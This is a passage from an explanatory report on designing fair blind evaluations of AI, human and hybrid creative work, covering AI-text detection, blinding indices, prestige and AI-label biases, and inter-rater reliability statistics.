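
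### Images, strategy and execution

At the Lloyds breakfast, the audience could not agree on which strategy was AI's but could generally recognise its visuals. There is less research on images than on text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites one study in which people were modestly able to recognise AI art, and another in which detection depended on whether someone had pre-selected the AI's outputs or drawn them at random. Choosing the best of twenty drafts may therefore make an AI-only arm's work harder to recognise as well as better.

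A strategy is easier to disguise because an experimenter can change its wording without changing the plan. But the plan itself may still point to AI. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built *IdeaLens*, a detector that reads only an outline of a text, so it has to rely on what the text says rather than how it is worded. To test it, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI stories. Pangram, a commercial detector that relies on wording, flagged 8% of these stories as AI, while IdeaLens flagged 68%. When AI systems wrote texts from full human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%, compared with more than 96% when the outlines also came from AI.

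IdeaLens tends to rate ideas as AI-generated when they cite numbers without the context needed to check them, or claim more than their evidence supports. It tends to rate them as human when they name references a reader could look up, or discuss drawbacks and open problems. An experienced strategist might learn to notice these signs, although the breakfast audience evidently had not.

### Measuring whether blinding held

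Since recognition varies so much between judges, an experimenter should measure it. Once a judge has submitted all her scores, the experimenter shows her the entries again and asks whether each came from AI or from people, with "don't know" as a third answer. Asking earlier would prompt her to look for AI while she scores. Answers also become less reliable in long sessions. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, accuracy fell after about 30 items and people increasingly answered "fake".

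Drug trials face the same problem when patients work out whether they have the drug or the placebo. In 2004 the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index that researchers calculate separately for each arm:

blinding index = share of right guesses − share of wrong guesses

The total includes "don't know" answers. The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if guessing is random, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives the usual rule of thumb, which accepts values between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3 under a looser standard.

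Suppose ten judges each guess the source of one AI-only campaign and one human-only campaign. The table shows two possible sets of answers about the human campaign.

| Campaign | "AI" | "Human" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Human-only, suspicious judges | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Human-only, discerning judges | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |

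The suspicious judges could hardly tell the two campaigns apart, although an index of 0.4 for the AI campaign suggests that blinding failed. They answered "AI" almost as often for the human campaign as for the AI one. Their indices for the two campaigns add up to only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the discerning judges. In a Chinese acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who had the sham treatment also thought theirs was real.

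The percentage of right answers alone would not show this. AI produced about 93% of the ideas in the contest run by Hu and colleagues, so a judge who answered "AI" every time would have been right about 93% of the time without recognising anything. Her index would be 1 for the AI ideas and −1 for the human ones, which add up to 0.

Ten judges are too few to show whether judges can recognise AI work. With ten guesses, an index of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, and reducing that to 0.2 takes about 60 independent guesses. Adding a hybrid arm also changes the score for random guessing. Someone guessing at random among three sources is wrong two times in three and scores −0.33 on average. Counting each wrong guess as half a guess brings that average back to 0.

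Two medical trials comparing AI with human staff have used the index. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material on newborns' brains. The table shows both trials' results alongside those of the nine freelancers, who had no "don't know" option.

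| Judges | Index for AI's work | Index for people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Senior radiologists | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Freelancers who rarely or never wrote with AI | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Freelancers who often wrote with AI | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Blinding worked in the medical trials, probably because a measurement or a standard diagnosis leaves little room for style, unlike open-ended work.

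### Comparing judges who guessed right with the rest

If blinding failed, the next step is to check whether recognising the AI work changed the scores. Suppose the six judges who recognised the AI-only campaign gave it an average of 5.5, and the other four gave it 7.0. That gap alone doesn't show that recognition lowered the campaign's score by 1.5 points.

The six judges may be more experienced, and experienced judges may both recognise AI more easily and expect more from a campaign. The judges may also have based their guesses on their scores. A judge who thinks AI writes badly may dislike a campaign for other reasons and conclude that AI made it.

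The short-story study shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The graduate students recognised AI stories more often than the lay judges did, and rated them 1.25 points below the human ones on a five-point scale. The lay judges also recognised most of the AI stories, but rated the AI stories 1.19 points above the human ones. Recognition alone therefore does not make judges mark AI down. The two groups also seem to have valued different things. The students gave higher creativity scores to stories that differed more from others written around the same words, while the lay judges gave higher scores to stories that used more distinct words. The students may have marked the AI stories down for being alike, which would be a fair criticism of human stories too.

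The experimenter can partly correct for this by checking how the same judges scored the human campaign. If the six who recognised the AI also gave that campaign half a point less than the other four did, general strictness explains half a point of the 1.5-point gap. The remaining point could still be a difference in taste. Dropping the judges who guessed right would be worse, because it might remove the most experienced ones. For a clean test, the experimenter has to choose at random which judges learn the source.

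It also helps to ask judges what gave the work away, as Russell and colleagues did. If they mention quotation marks, the experimenter can remove that clue, but an answer such as "no surprises" is a judgment of quality.

### Templates, length limits and copy-editing

The easiest way to make AI work harder to recognise is to put all the entries into a common template. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, compared stories that 12 AI models and five creative-writing students wrote from the same prompt. Before the judging, they removed titles and any opening lines in which the AI announced its story, and gave all the paragraphs the same spacing. A template can also standardise punctuation, which varies between models. According to Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks and Anthropic's Claude puts spaces around its dashes, at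 least in news articles.

A template doesn't change the writing itself, so it does little harm to the work being judged but also hides few signs of AI use. The frequent users in the freelancer experiment mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. The graduate students reached 94% on stories too short to have much formatting.

Matching length removes an obvious difference and a source of bias, since people tend to rate longer descriptions more highly. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams suggested a range of 250 to 1,200 words to their human writers, to match the AI stories. The limit has to be in words, because the AI's short stories contained more words than the human ones even though all had a maximum of five sentences. Matching length is not enough to hide who wrote a text, however, since the freelancers recognised AI articles that were about as long as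 the human ones. A very short limit makes recognition harder but leaves less work to judge.

Human copy-editing goes further. The frequent users knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, so proofreading every entry removes a clue without changing the meaning much. Removing AI's habits takes much heavier editing. Rajendhran and colleagues note that AI text remains largely AI-generated after people have edited it. Their 17 writers hid the AI's wording from Pangram by rewriting every story from scratch. Paying writers to do this in an experiment would add human skill to every AI-only entry and make that arm a hybrid one.

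### Rewriting every entry with a language model

A language model can rewrite thousands of entries in one style, but this can remove a lot from them. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the ideas in their study. They told it to simplify technical language, drop branded names and metaphors, and keep the main mechanism and main benefits of any idea that listed many components.

Rewriting the human entries with an AI model makes them sound like AI, so judges can no longer tell the arms apart by style or vocabulary. When Rajendhran and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase outlines of human texts, the share of the wording that the AI detector Pangram classed as human fell from 8.5% to 0.3%.

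The most obvious drawback of retelling work in plain third-person prose is that the writer's voice is lost. A joke about packing is no longer funny, and a panel that reads the retelling cannot credit the joke's writer for the humour.

Rewriting also gives human teams help they did not have while working, by smoothing clumsy sentences. This probably favoured the human side in that contest, which makes the AI's win more convincing. But GPT-4.1, which did the rewriting, was also a competitor. It may convey ideas like its own more faithfully than unfamiliar ones, and nobody can tell from the scores whether it did. Using a model that is not in the contest avoids this problem.

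Paraphrasing can also change an idea's meaning. The paraphrased outlines stayed close to the originals, averaging 0.93 on a similarity measure that gives unrelated outlines 0.39. Even with a high average, a rewrite can lose one decisive detail, such as the condition that makes an offer affordable. An instruction to keep only the main mechanism is most likely to harm ideas whose strength lies in their technical detail. Someone outside the panel should therefore compare each rewrite with its original.

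Finally, rewriting may not hide an entry's source. Hu and colleagues refined their instructions in pilot tests to reduce style cues, but in their account of the judging they do not mention asking judges to guess the source. An AI judge may be able to identify the source despite the rewriting. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas in 99.3% of human texts that AI had written up or edited, and in 89.2% of texts that were entirely AI's work. Some of the edits were slight and the texts averaged about 750 words, so a rewritten idea of 100 words should be harder to attribute. An experimenter can cheaply test the rewritten entries on such a model before hiring judges. If the model cannot tell the arms apart, her judges probably can't either.

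### When style is part of the quality

Researchers who rewrite entries want to compare ideas and treat the wording as incidental. This is reasonable for a research proposal or a company strategy, since someone else will carry out the plan and its phrasing will soon be forgotten.

Their opponents answer that a client buys the work as it stands. The wording of a slogan is most of what the agency sells, so a panel that reads a paraphrase is judging a different product. They can add that AI's recognisable style is sometimes a fault. Originality came up in 23.7% of the frequent users' explanations, usually because the AI's writing was safe and unsurprising. If a reader spots AI by its dullness, a fair score should include that dullness, and hiding it would protect the AI from a criticism that customers might share.

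The objection is strong for advertising copy and fiction but weak for plans. For work that combines the two, like the Lloyds campaign, the experimenter can have one panel score the original entries and another score plain rewrites. Suppose the human-only arm leads by 0.6 standard deviations on the originals and by 0.2 on the rewrites. Then the ideas account for about 0.2 of the lead, and the other 0.4 comes from the writing, from judges who recognised the AI work and marked it down, or both. If the blinding index for the originals is near zero, recognition is an unlikely explanation and the 0.4 comes mostly from the writing. If the index is high, the experimenter cannot tell how much of the 0.4 comes from each.

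## How famous names and AI labels change scores

Judges may score an entry differently when they know who made it. Prestige bias is a change in score caused by the maker's reputation, and a label effect is a change caused by being told that AI made the work or helped make it. Researchers measure both by showing different judges the same work under different names or labels, so that any gap in scores comes from what the judges were told.

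### A Nobel laureate and a junior author

Academic journals ask other researchers to review a paper before they publish it, and a paper, like a campaign, has no single correct answer to check against. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested reviewers with a real finance paper by two members of their own team. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so its reputation could not favour either.

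A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which had not appeared online. Reviewers saw only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or no name. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so an author's name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
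|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name also raised the answers to all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

The rejection rates give a rough effect size. If reviewers' opinions of the paper follow a bell curve and everyone rejects below the same point on it, Smith's name raised opinions by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with no name, and Inoua's lowered them by about 0.4, for a total gap of about 1.15. This was a single paper under one of the most famous names in its field, so a well-known advertising agency's name would probably sway judges less.

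### A conference splits its reviewers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied ordinary differences in reputation across 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and employers. Most papers went to two reviewers from each group.

The researchers estimated each paper's quality from the blind reviewers' scores, then checked whether reviewers who saw the names favoured certain authors more than quality explained. For papers of the same estimated quality, these reviewers' odds of recommending a paper were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if an author was from a top university and 2.10 times as high if an author was from a top company. (Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.) A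 paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review would have a 41% chance if its author worked for a top company. The three advantages were equivalent to increases in paper quality of 0.61, 0.57 and 0.92 standard deviations.

These figures may be too high. Two blind reviewers' quality scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the estimate of quality was rough. If famous authors do write better papers, a rough estimate captures only part of that advantage, and the rest gets counted as an effect of the name. The reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review, so the two groups differed in more than what they could see. *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

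Huber and colleagues avoided both problems by using one paper and anonymous invitations. The two experiments found bias in the same direction, and a three-year randomised trial by the British Ecological Society also found less reviewer bias when journals hid authors' identities.

### The orchestra screen

The best-known evidence for blind judging comes from music. In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen. According to The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), the screen was meant to stop conductors from choosing their own students and personal favourites. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied audition records from eight orchestras and concluded that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning a final severalfold.

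Across all the auditions, women did slightly worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that blind auditions attracted more women, including weaker players, so they compared musicians who had auditioned both ways. In preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, women advanced 28.6% of the time with a screen and 19.3% without one. In semifinals, women advanced less often with a screen (38.5%) than without one (56.8%).

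The claim about finals depends on very few people. Women won 4 of 17 appearances behind a screen and 2 of 23 without one. If the screen made no difference, at least four of those six wins would occur behind the screen by chance about one time in five.

In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019), Pallesen argues that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that the screen helped women. One of the main results has a p-value of 0.042, which passes the usual 5% test, but it is one of at least eight tests, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.33. The statistician Andrew Gelman added that he could not work out how the researchers had calculated the 50% figure. Goldin replied that it came from musicians who had auditioned both with and without the screen, and that it applied only to certain rounds. The researchers warn in the study that some of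 their estimates are imprecise and that one goes in the opposite direction.

The critics are right that the data cannot establish the size of the effect, or even its direction. A study this small could easily miss an effect, so the screen may still have had one. The experiments on reviewers are better evidence for hiding names, because the researchers decided which reviewers saw them.

### Labels that say "AI"

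*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on AI labels, 16 in total, with 27,491 participants. Most participants read a poem or story that ChatGPT had written. Some were told that AI had written it, and others that a person had.

In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, an AI label lowered story ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by varying the genre and point of view, replacing human characters with aliens and robots, having people read about AI's impressive abilities before the story, or giving the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

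The most important result for hybrid teams comes from *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Readers marked writing down as harshly when told that a person had used AI as a tool as when they believed AI had written it alone. The label lowered scores mainly because it made the writing seem less authentic.

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij pooled experiments published between 2017 and September 2024. An AI label had a small negative effect on how people perceived an image and on their emotional response to it, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it. The effects varied a good deal with the viewers' age, the style of the art and the setting, so De Rooij doubts that the bias is a permanent feature of how people see AI art.

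The penalty can also disappear when researchers measure what people do. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

Labels may also change how much effort people make. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed American and Dutch adults identical slogans for a public health campaign. Those who believed AI had written the slogans were 13% less likely to offer one of their own. Judges who know an entry came from AI might write less careful comments, though the experiment did not test that.

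According to *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), AI judges favour work with a human label even more strongly than people do. An experimenter who replaces a human panel with an AI judge should therefore still remove the labels.

### Are these biases large enough to change a winner?

To compare the 6.2% penalty with the other figures, suppose ratings on a seven-point scale average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The penalty is then 0.31 points, or about 0.24 standard deviations. The table compares the biases with some of the gaps between arms from earlier sections.

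| | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| **Biases** | |
| Nobel laureate's name instead of a junior author's (Huber and colleagues) | about 1.15 |
| Author from a top company (Tomkins and colleagues) | 0.92 |
| Famous author (Tomkins and colleagues) | 0.61 |
| AI label on creative writing (Raj and colleagues) | about 0.24 |
| **Gaps between arms** | |
| AI teams' lead over human teams (Hu and colleagues) | 1.50 |
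| Individuals' gain from AI at Procter & Gamble | 0.37 |
| Average shortfall of hybrid teams (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 0.23 |

Some rows measure effects against the spread among reviewers and others against the spread among pieces of work, so the units are not quite the same. Still, a famous name could outweigh most of the gaps that experimenters look for. An AI label could cancel about two thirds of the gain at Procter & Gamble, but not the lead that the AI teams had over the human teams. Adding judges doesn't remove these biases if all the judges share them.

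A label also distorts augmentation and synergy differently. In the first section's example, human-only campaigns averaged 6.0, hybrid ones 6.5 and AI-only ones 7.0. If a label lowers both the hybrid and AI-only scores by 6.2%, they fall to about 6.1 and 6.6. Augmentation, the hybrid team's lead over people, shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Synergy, measured here against AI alone, barely changes because the label lowers both scores.

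### How reputation enters a contest between teams

A famous agency's name may influence who agrees to judge, even if the organiser later deletes it from the entry. Among researchers who replied to an invitation to review a paper, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were also more lenient than those who received anonymous invitations. An organiser should therefore recruit judges without saying who is competing, and assign entries to them at random.

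House style is harder to remove than a name or an AI label. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Orchestras largely avoid the problem because every candidate plays the same short excerpts, and some lay a carpet to muffle footsteps that might reveal a player's sex. An agency known for one kind of joke can't hide its style without giving up that kind of joke.

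AI products have reputations too. In the label experiments, general readers still marked down AI work after learning how capable the system was. But a marketing director may hope a system wins because she has just bought it at great expense, or hope it loses because she fears for her team's jobs. Organisers should therefore hide the product's name as well as the fact that AI took part.

A judge or organiser may also gain from a particular result. Rory Sutherland, for example, judged the Lloyds test although his agency had a stake in the result. Nothing suggests that he judged unfairly, but an outsider would have been a safer choice.

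Hiding who made each entry limits how far a judge with a stake in the result can favour a side, but it also stops honest judges from noticing a conflict of interest. At the computer science conference, 59 of the 121 reviewers who saw names had a declared conflict, compared with 47 of the 121 who did not see them, although the difference could be due to chance. The organiser should therefore collect each judge's ties to the teams, agencies and AI suppliers beforehand and check them against the list of entrants. An organiser with a stake in the result can still tilt the contest through the brief or the rules, which is a reason to have someone without a stake write them.

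### Why judges should score before they talk

Discussion can give one judge most of the influence over a panel's score. Suppose the most senior of five judges speaks first, and the other four then move their scores halfway towards his. His opinion now makes up 60% of the average (his own fifth plus half of each of the other four), and each colleague's makes up 10%. If he overrates a campaign by two points, the panel's average rises by 1.2 points instead of 0.4.

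The panel also becomes less reliable. If the judges' errors are independent and equally large, this weighting makes five judges only as accurate as two and a half. But their scores are closer together, so anyone who sees only the final scoresheets will think the panel agreed unusually well.

Some organisations formally give a senior person the final say. In the orchestras that Goldin and Rouse studied, the music director usually joined only for the finals and could overrule the committee. Only 17% of final rounds were blind, so the director could generally see the players. A screen in the early rounds protects candidates from being eliminated then because of who they are, but it doesn't protect them from the director's preferences in the final.

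Judges should therefore submit written scores before anyone speaks. Tomkins and colleagues closed their experiment before the reviewers talked to one another or the blind group learned the authors' names.

Discussion still helps, because one judge may have spotted a false claim the others missed. The judges can talk after submitting their scores, with the most junior speaking first, and record any changes separately. A company can use the revised scores to choose a campaign, while an experimenter should compare the arms on the original ones.

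### The case for telling the judges

Opponents of blind judging argue that clients don't buy anonymous work. Clients want to know who will answer for a misleading claim, whether the agency has delivered before, and whether AI made the images, which may affect who owns them. *The Peer Review Process* makes a similar argument about science, where a reviewer who knows who wrote a paper can check it against the author's earlier work. In 2011 the American Economic Association decided to stop hiding authors' names from its reviewers, partly because reviewers could not assess authors' possible conflicts of interest without them.

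A name can also improve a judge's estimate when her own reading is unreliable. Suppose famous authors' papers are better by 0.5 standard deviations on average, and a single reading has a reliability of 0.38, the correlation between two blind reviewers at the conference. The best estimate gives the reading a weight of 0.38 and the average for that kind of author a weight of 0.62. A famous name then raises the estimate by 0.62 × 0.5, or 0.31 standard deviations.

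This argument justifies a smaller bonus from a panel than from one judge. Averaging four readings raises the reliability to about 0.71, so the deserved bonus falls to 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.15. But if each of the four judges adds 0.31, the average includes the full 0.31, about twice the deserved bonus, even though each judge has reasoned sensibly. It is better for the judges to score blind and for the organiser to add the track record once, at the end.

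Track record matters less in an experiment comparing ways of working than when choosing a supplier. The AI label can still matter because customers may see it too. If a company has to disclose its use of AI, the public's reaction will affect the campaign's results, and a blind panel cannot measure that reaction.

### Blind first, then disclosed

In a two-stage design, judges first submit scores for every entry without knowing its source. The experimenter then tells them who or what made each entry, and they score it again. The first scores measure the work, and the change between the two measures the effect of knowing the source. *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift* describes an experiment of this kind in which 92 people rated four AI-generated images, first without labels and then with them. The ratings changed between the two stages, and the change depended on the label.

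Scores can also change because judges see the work a second time. To allow for this, the experimenter can have some randomly chosen judges score everything twice without learning the sources. The averages in the table are invented.

| Judges | Entries | First score | Second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the sources | Human-only | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| Learn the sources | Hybrid | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
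| Never learn them | Human-only | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| Never learn them | Hybrid | 6.5 | 6.6 | +0.1 |

Judging the work a second time raises both teams' scores by 0.1. Beyond that, disclosing the sources raised the human-only score by 0.1 and lowered the hybrid score by 0.4. The hybrid team's 0.5 lead in blind judging disappears once judges know the sources.

Having the same judges score work again after they learn its source probably underestimates the effect, because people don't like to contradict a score they have just given. At the conference, reviewers who had scored blind later learned the authors' names and discussed the papers, but changed only 41 scores out of nearly 1,000. Reviewers who had seen the names all along changed 32. A separate panel that sees the sources from the start avoids this problem, but differences in taste between the two panels add noise, so the experimenter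 needs more judges.

She must also decide whether to use false labels. Raj and colleagues could tell readers that a person had written ChatGPT's story, which completely separates the effect of the label from the effect of the work. Tomkins and colleagues ruled out lying to anyone in their experiment, and a contest with real agencies and clients would probably have to do the same. With true labels, she learns how judges react to work they know is AI-made, but not how they would have reacted to the same work under a human name.

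Scores from judges who were told who or what made the work are still a panel's opinion, so a client worried about customers' reactions should also run the labelled campaign on a small scale and count the sales.

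## How far judges must agree, and how many teams are needed

Judges who don't know who made an entry can still score it very differently. If their scores are unrelated, the panel's verdict is little better than chance, so researchers usually report how far their judges agreed. Agreement figures are easy to misread, because the same scores give very different values depending on the method of calculation. Even if judges agree perfectly, a few entries are weak evidence about the ways of working that produced them.

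### Calculating an intraclass correlation

Suppose three judges score four holiday campaigns from 1 to 10.

| Campaign | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The judges put the campaigns in much the same order, but Judge 1 is far more generous than Judge 3. To separate these two facts, statisticians treat each score as a sum:

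score = overall average + campaign effect + judge effect + leftover

Campaign A's scores average 2 points above the overall average of 5, and so do Judge 1's. The expected score from Judge 1 for campaign A is therefore 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. The actual score is 10, a difference of 1 point. Such differences include the effects of a judge's particular liking for a campaign, carelessness and the mood of the day.

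The next step is to find how much each part varies, using the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

- Leftovers: the squares of the twelve leftovers add up to 6. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a variance of 1.
- Campaigns: the four campaign averages have a variance of 3.33. Averaging three judges leaves a third of the leftover variance in that figure, so the campaigns themselves account for 3.33 − 0.33 = 3.
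- Judges: the three judges' averages have a variance of 4. A quarter of the leftover variance is in that figure, so differences in generosity account for 3.75.

The ICC is the campaigns' share of the total, so it depends on what researchers include in the total. To measure consistency, meaning whether judges see the same differences between campaigns, they leave out generosity and get 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. To measure absolute agreement, meaning whether judges give the same scores, they include it and get 3 / (3 + 3.75 + 1) = 0.39.

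They also have to decide whether to describe one judge or the whole panel. Averaging three judges' scores divides every source of variance except the campaigns' own by three, which raises both figures.

| | One judge | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Consistency is enough when every judge scores every entry, because a generous judge then raises every arm's scores equally. Absolute agreement matters when different judges score different entries or, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, when entries have to reach a fixed mark.

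*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). They differ in whether they measure absolute agreement or consistency, whether they apply to one judge or the average of several, and whether the judges represent a wider population. In the most common notation, ICC(2,4) measures absolute agreement for the average of four judges, and ICC(3,5) measures consistency for the average of five. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.90" can't tell which form the researchers used.

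Cronbach's alpha is another name for the consistency ICC of the panel's average, so it is 0.90 here. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar name but measures something else:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example, the squared difference between two judges' scores for the same campaign averages 9.5. It averages 12.4 between any two of the twelve scores, whatever the campaign. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 9.5 / 12.4, or 0.23, although another statistic called alpha is 0.90 for the same scores. Krippendorff's is lower because it counts differences in judges' generosity as disagreement and describes single scores, not averages. Researchers use it because it can handle missing scores, rankings and categories.

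### How many judges a panel needs

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability R of the average of k judges from the reliability r of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the consistency figures above, 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.90, as in the table. Rearranging the formula gives the reliability of one judge from that of a panel, and then the number of judges needed to reach a target T:

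r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

judges needed = T × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − T))

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 148 teams of three students design products, and most teams had some access to AI. Four experts scored every proposal, and the ICC for their average creativity score was 0.44. The five judges who scored ideas for Hu and colleagues (2026) reached an ICC of 0.75 on usefulness.

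| Experiment | Judges | ICC of the panel's average | Implied ICC of one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 21 |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 7 |

The second panel looks much better, but the two studies used different forms of ICC. Huang and colleagues measured absolute agreement, and some of their experts scored much more generously than others, with individual averages from 3.05 to 5.36. Hu and colleagues measured consistency, which ignores such differences.

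The first panel's consistency can be estimated from other figures that Huang and colleagues publish. Differences between proposals had a variance of 0.292, differences in experts' generosity had a variance of 1.089, and the remaining unexplained variance was 0.629. Without generosity, one expert's ICC is 0.292 / (0.292 + 0.629), or about 0.32, and a panel needs about nine experts to reach 0.8. Nine is the more relevant figure for comparing arms because all four experts scored every proposal. Most of the gap between 21 and 7 therefore came from the choice of ICC form.

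The ICC also depends on how much the entries vary in quality. If the organiser of the holiday contest had shortlisted only strong campaigns, their variance might have been 1 instead of 3. The consistency ICC of one judge would then fall from 0.75 to 0.50, although the judges were no worse. Adding some very weak campaigns would raise it. Hu and colleagues report that the same five judges had ICCs for novelty ranging from 0.73 on one problem to 0.90 on another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises using at least three raters and a varied set of at least 30 cases. The four campaigns in the holiday example are far too few for a dependable estimate.

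### Is disagreement noise or taste?

The Spearman-Brown formula treats disagreement as random error that shrinks as judges are added. Huang and colleagues take this view of their experts' low agreement, arguing that noise in the ratings is unrelated to a team's arm, so it makes the results less precise without favouring any arm.

In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), Amidei, Piwek and Willis, who study software that writes text, questioned the common belief that human ratings are worth more when raters agree more. In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), they pointed out that most ratings in their field count as unreliable on the usual scales. They attribute this partly to differences in how people understand language, which no amount of training would remove, and recommend reporting correlations alongside agreement.

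The correlation between two judges' scores does not depend on how generous each judge is. In the example, Judges 1 and 3 differ by four points on average, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.83. Some apparent disagreement therefore disappears when researchers compare judges' relative preferences instead of their raw marks. The remaining disagreement could come from differences in taste or from noise.

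Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, looked for signs of personal taste in experts' scores of 307 product ideas. AI systems had generated the ideas from patents in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry. The 27 experts used a written scale for each of six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. On the language-technology ideas, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.48 for market size and 0.33 for innovativeness, but −0.23 for whether customers needed the product. A negative alpha means the experts disagreed more than they would by chance.

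Hirota and colleagues also compared each pair of experts' lists of above-average ideas, dividing the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. They found higher agreement on this measure and concluded that experts share some sense of which ideas are strong. But two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure and about 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, so a higher score doesn't by itself show more agreement.

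Their better evidence comes from asking AI judges to predict an expert's score after seeing up to nine ideas that either the same expert or other experts had scored. If disagreement were only noise, it wouldn't matter whose scores the AI judges saw. With nine examples, the AI judges' lists of above-average ideas matched the expert's better on five of the six qualities when the examples came from that expert. For technical validity, the overlap was 0.71, compared with 0.59 when the examples came from others. For innovativeness, other experts' scores were the better guide (0.76 against 0.72). Each list is relative to the judge's own midpoint, so the advantage can't come from some judges scoring more generously than others.

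One idea was to adapt a patented way of customising software to electronic medical records. The expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The model given that expert's earlier scores also gave it 2, while the model given other experts' scores gave it 4. Both models identified the idea as an extension of known uses of the patent, but they differed on how much novelty deserved a high mark.

So experts seem to have stable personal standards, but the size of the effect is less certain because no expert scored the same idea twice. An experimenter could measure it directly by having some judges score a sample of entries again after a few weeks. If the leftover variance in the holiday example is 1, and a judge's repeated scores for the same campaign have a variance of 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is taste. An experimenter who uses the two-stage design will already have these repeat scores from the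 judges who never learn the sources.

Averaging is still reasonable when the panel's disagreements reflect taste, if the experimenter wants to know what such judges prefer on average. But she should also publish the gap between arms for each judge, because groups of judges can differ systematically. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives experts and laypeople as an example. In Huang and colleagues' panel, the two industry experts put the gain from early access to AI at 0.78 points, and the two doctoral researchers put it at 0.20. This may be another example, but with only two people in each group, the difference could come from the individuals rather than their professions.

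### How a panel can manufacture agreement

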